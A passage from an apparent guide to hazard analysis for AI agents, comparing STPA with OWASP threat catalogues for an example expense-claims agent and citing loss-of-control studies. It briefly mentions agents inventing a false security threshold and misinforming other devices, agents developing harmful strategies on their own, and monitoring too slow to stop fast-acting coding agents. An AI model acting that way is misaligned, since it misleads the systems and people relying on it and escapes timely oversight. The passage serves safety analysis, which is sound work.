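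### What a fully linked table leaves open

Every entry and every hazard already had a link before anyone thought of the misread receipt or the forgotten suspension. Linking every entry shows that the analyst used everything in the catalogue, but the catalogue may still omit some causes of the hazards, and the list of hazards may itself be incomplete.

Some hazards would have no matching threat entry. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied a modified form of STPA to an assistant that recommends outdoor trails. With help from GPT-4o, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One of the 50 is that users have no way to withdraw consent to the use of their data. None of OWASP's 17 entries covers this hazard, which exists without an attacker because the developers never built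 the function.

A long list of hazards can still be incomplete. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, say they know of no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, that can guarantee finding every hazard. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, expect different analysts to produce different sets of hazards from the same sources. STPA's narrower advantage is that it makes the analyst consider late, missing and overlong commands even when no known attack involves them.

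### Causes that a threat list tends to omit

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Most of the causes it describes need no attacker. The last column of the table adds invented equivalents for the expense-claims agent.

| Kind of cause | Example from the analysis | Equivalent for expense claims |
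|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback | The developers of a model have no contact with the people who collected its data | Finance settles a query but the agent never learns of it |
| Wrong understanding | A doctor doesn't know why the alarm sounded and orders the wrong test | A reviewer assumes that the agent has already checked the exchange rate |
| Malfunction | An insulin pump releases too little insulin | The payment system drops a transfer without reporting it |
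| Change over time | Retraining or wider use outpaces the safeguards | A new model reads receipts differently, but the old checks stay in place |

Testing the model alone isn't enough. Even if the sepsis system's alerts were acceptably accurate, a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a wrong alert or misread a correct one.

Delay is another cause of loss that a list of attacks can easily leave out. A correct order to stop an agent may have no effect if it arrives after the damage. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough given how fast such agents act. The expenses team would have the same problem if an alert about a wrong payment arrived after the bank had sent the money.

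Tetteh and colleagues found similar problems when they analysed their own STPA tool. Only one of their five example hazards, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, clearly requires an attacker. In another, the tool emails a report before anyone has resolved its validation errors.

An attacker could exploit many of these weaknesses, so a good threat analyst might also find some of them. The case studies can't show how common such causes are, and none of the three systems that Rismani and colleagues studied was an AI agent. However, the incident registry of Kumar and colleagues contains dozens of harmful failures that no adversary triggered, so these causes are not just theoretical.

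### Whether T5, T7 or more catalogues would close the gap

The catalogue already includes some failures without an attacker. The summary definition of T7 covers agents that develop harmful strategies on their own. OWASP's home security example for T5 also has no attacker. The agent invents a false security threshold and tells other devices that failed access attempts are low risk.

These entries help only a little with the expense-claims agent. T5 isn't among OWASP's nine, but the company could add it. It would apply if the agent stored €11 as the normal taxi fare and then disputed other employees' claims. It fits less well if the agent makes a single misreading that spreads no further. T7 doesn't cover the receipt, because OWASP distinguishes it from hallucinations and from "random error or prompt failure". An analyst wouldn't find the suspended payee by using either entry, since the agent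 invents nothing and has the right goal.

Adding other catalogues helps more, depending on what they list. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications includes misinformation, which covers false output more broadly than T5. Another list of attacks would mostly add new ways to deceive the agent, which may be useful for security but wouldn't help with a query that finance settled by telephone.

Barrett and colleagues offer a more useful list for this purpose, with prompts for each part of a control loop: the controller, the means of carrying out its commands, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. In their example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. The causes they identify include staff relying too much on the agent or miscalculating its error rate, and slow updates to its settings. They also consider commands of the wrong duration, such as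 taking the agent out of service but putting it back too soon. Similar questions about the expense-claims agent could lead to U10.

Barrett and colleagues describe this list as non-exhaustive. It covers only a simple arrangement in which people oversee a process that contains an AI, and leaves out systems with several interacting agents, such as the expanded expenses system with its logging, reporting and HR agents.

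The company can use as many catalogues as it has time for, but it should also check every command against STPA's four forms of unsafe control action, whether or not an entry suggests a problem. It should add causes without an entry to the crosswalk, with "none" in the entry column. Filtering the table by T-number will hide those rows, so anyone choosing safeguards should sort it by hazard.
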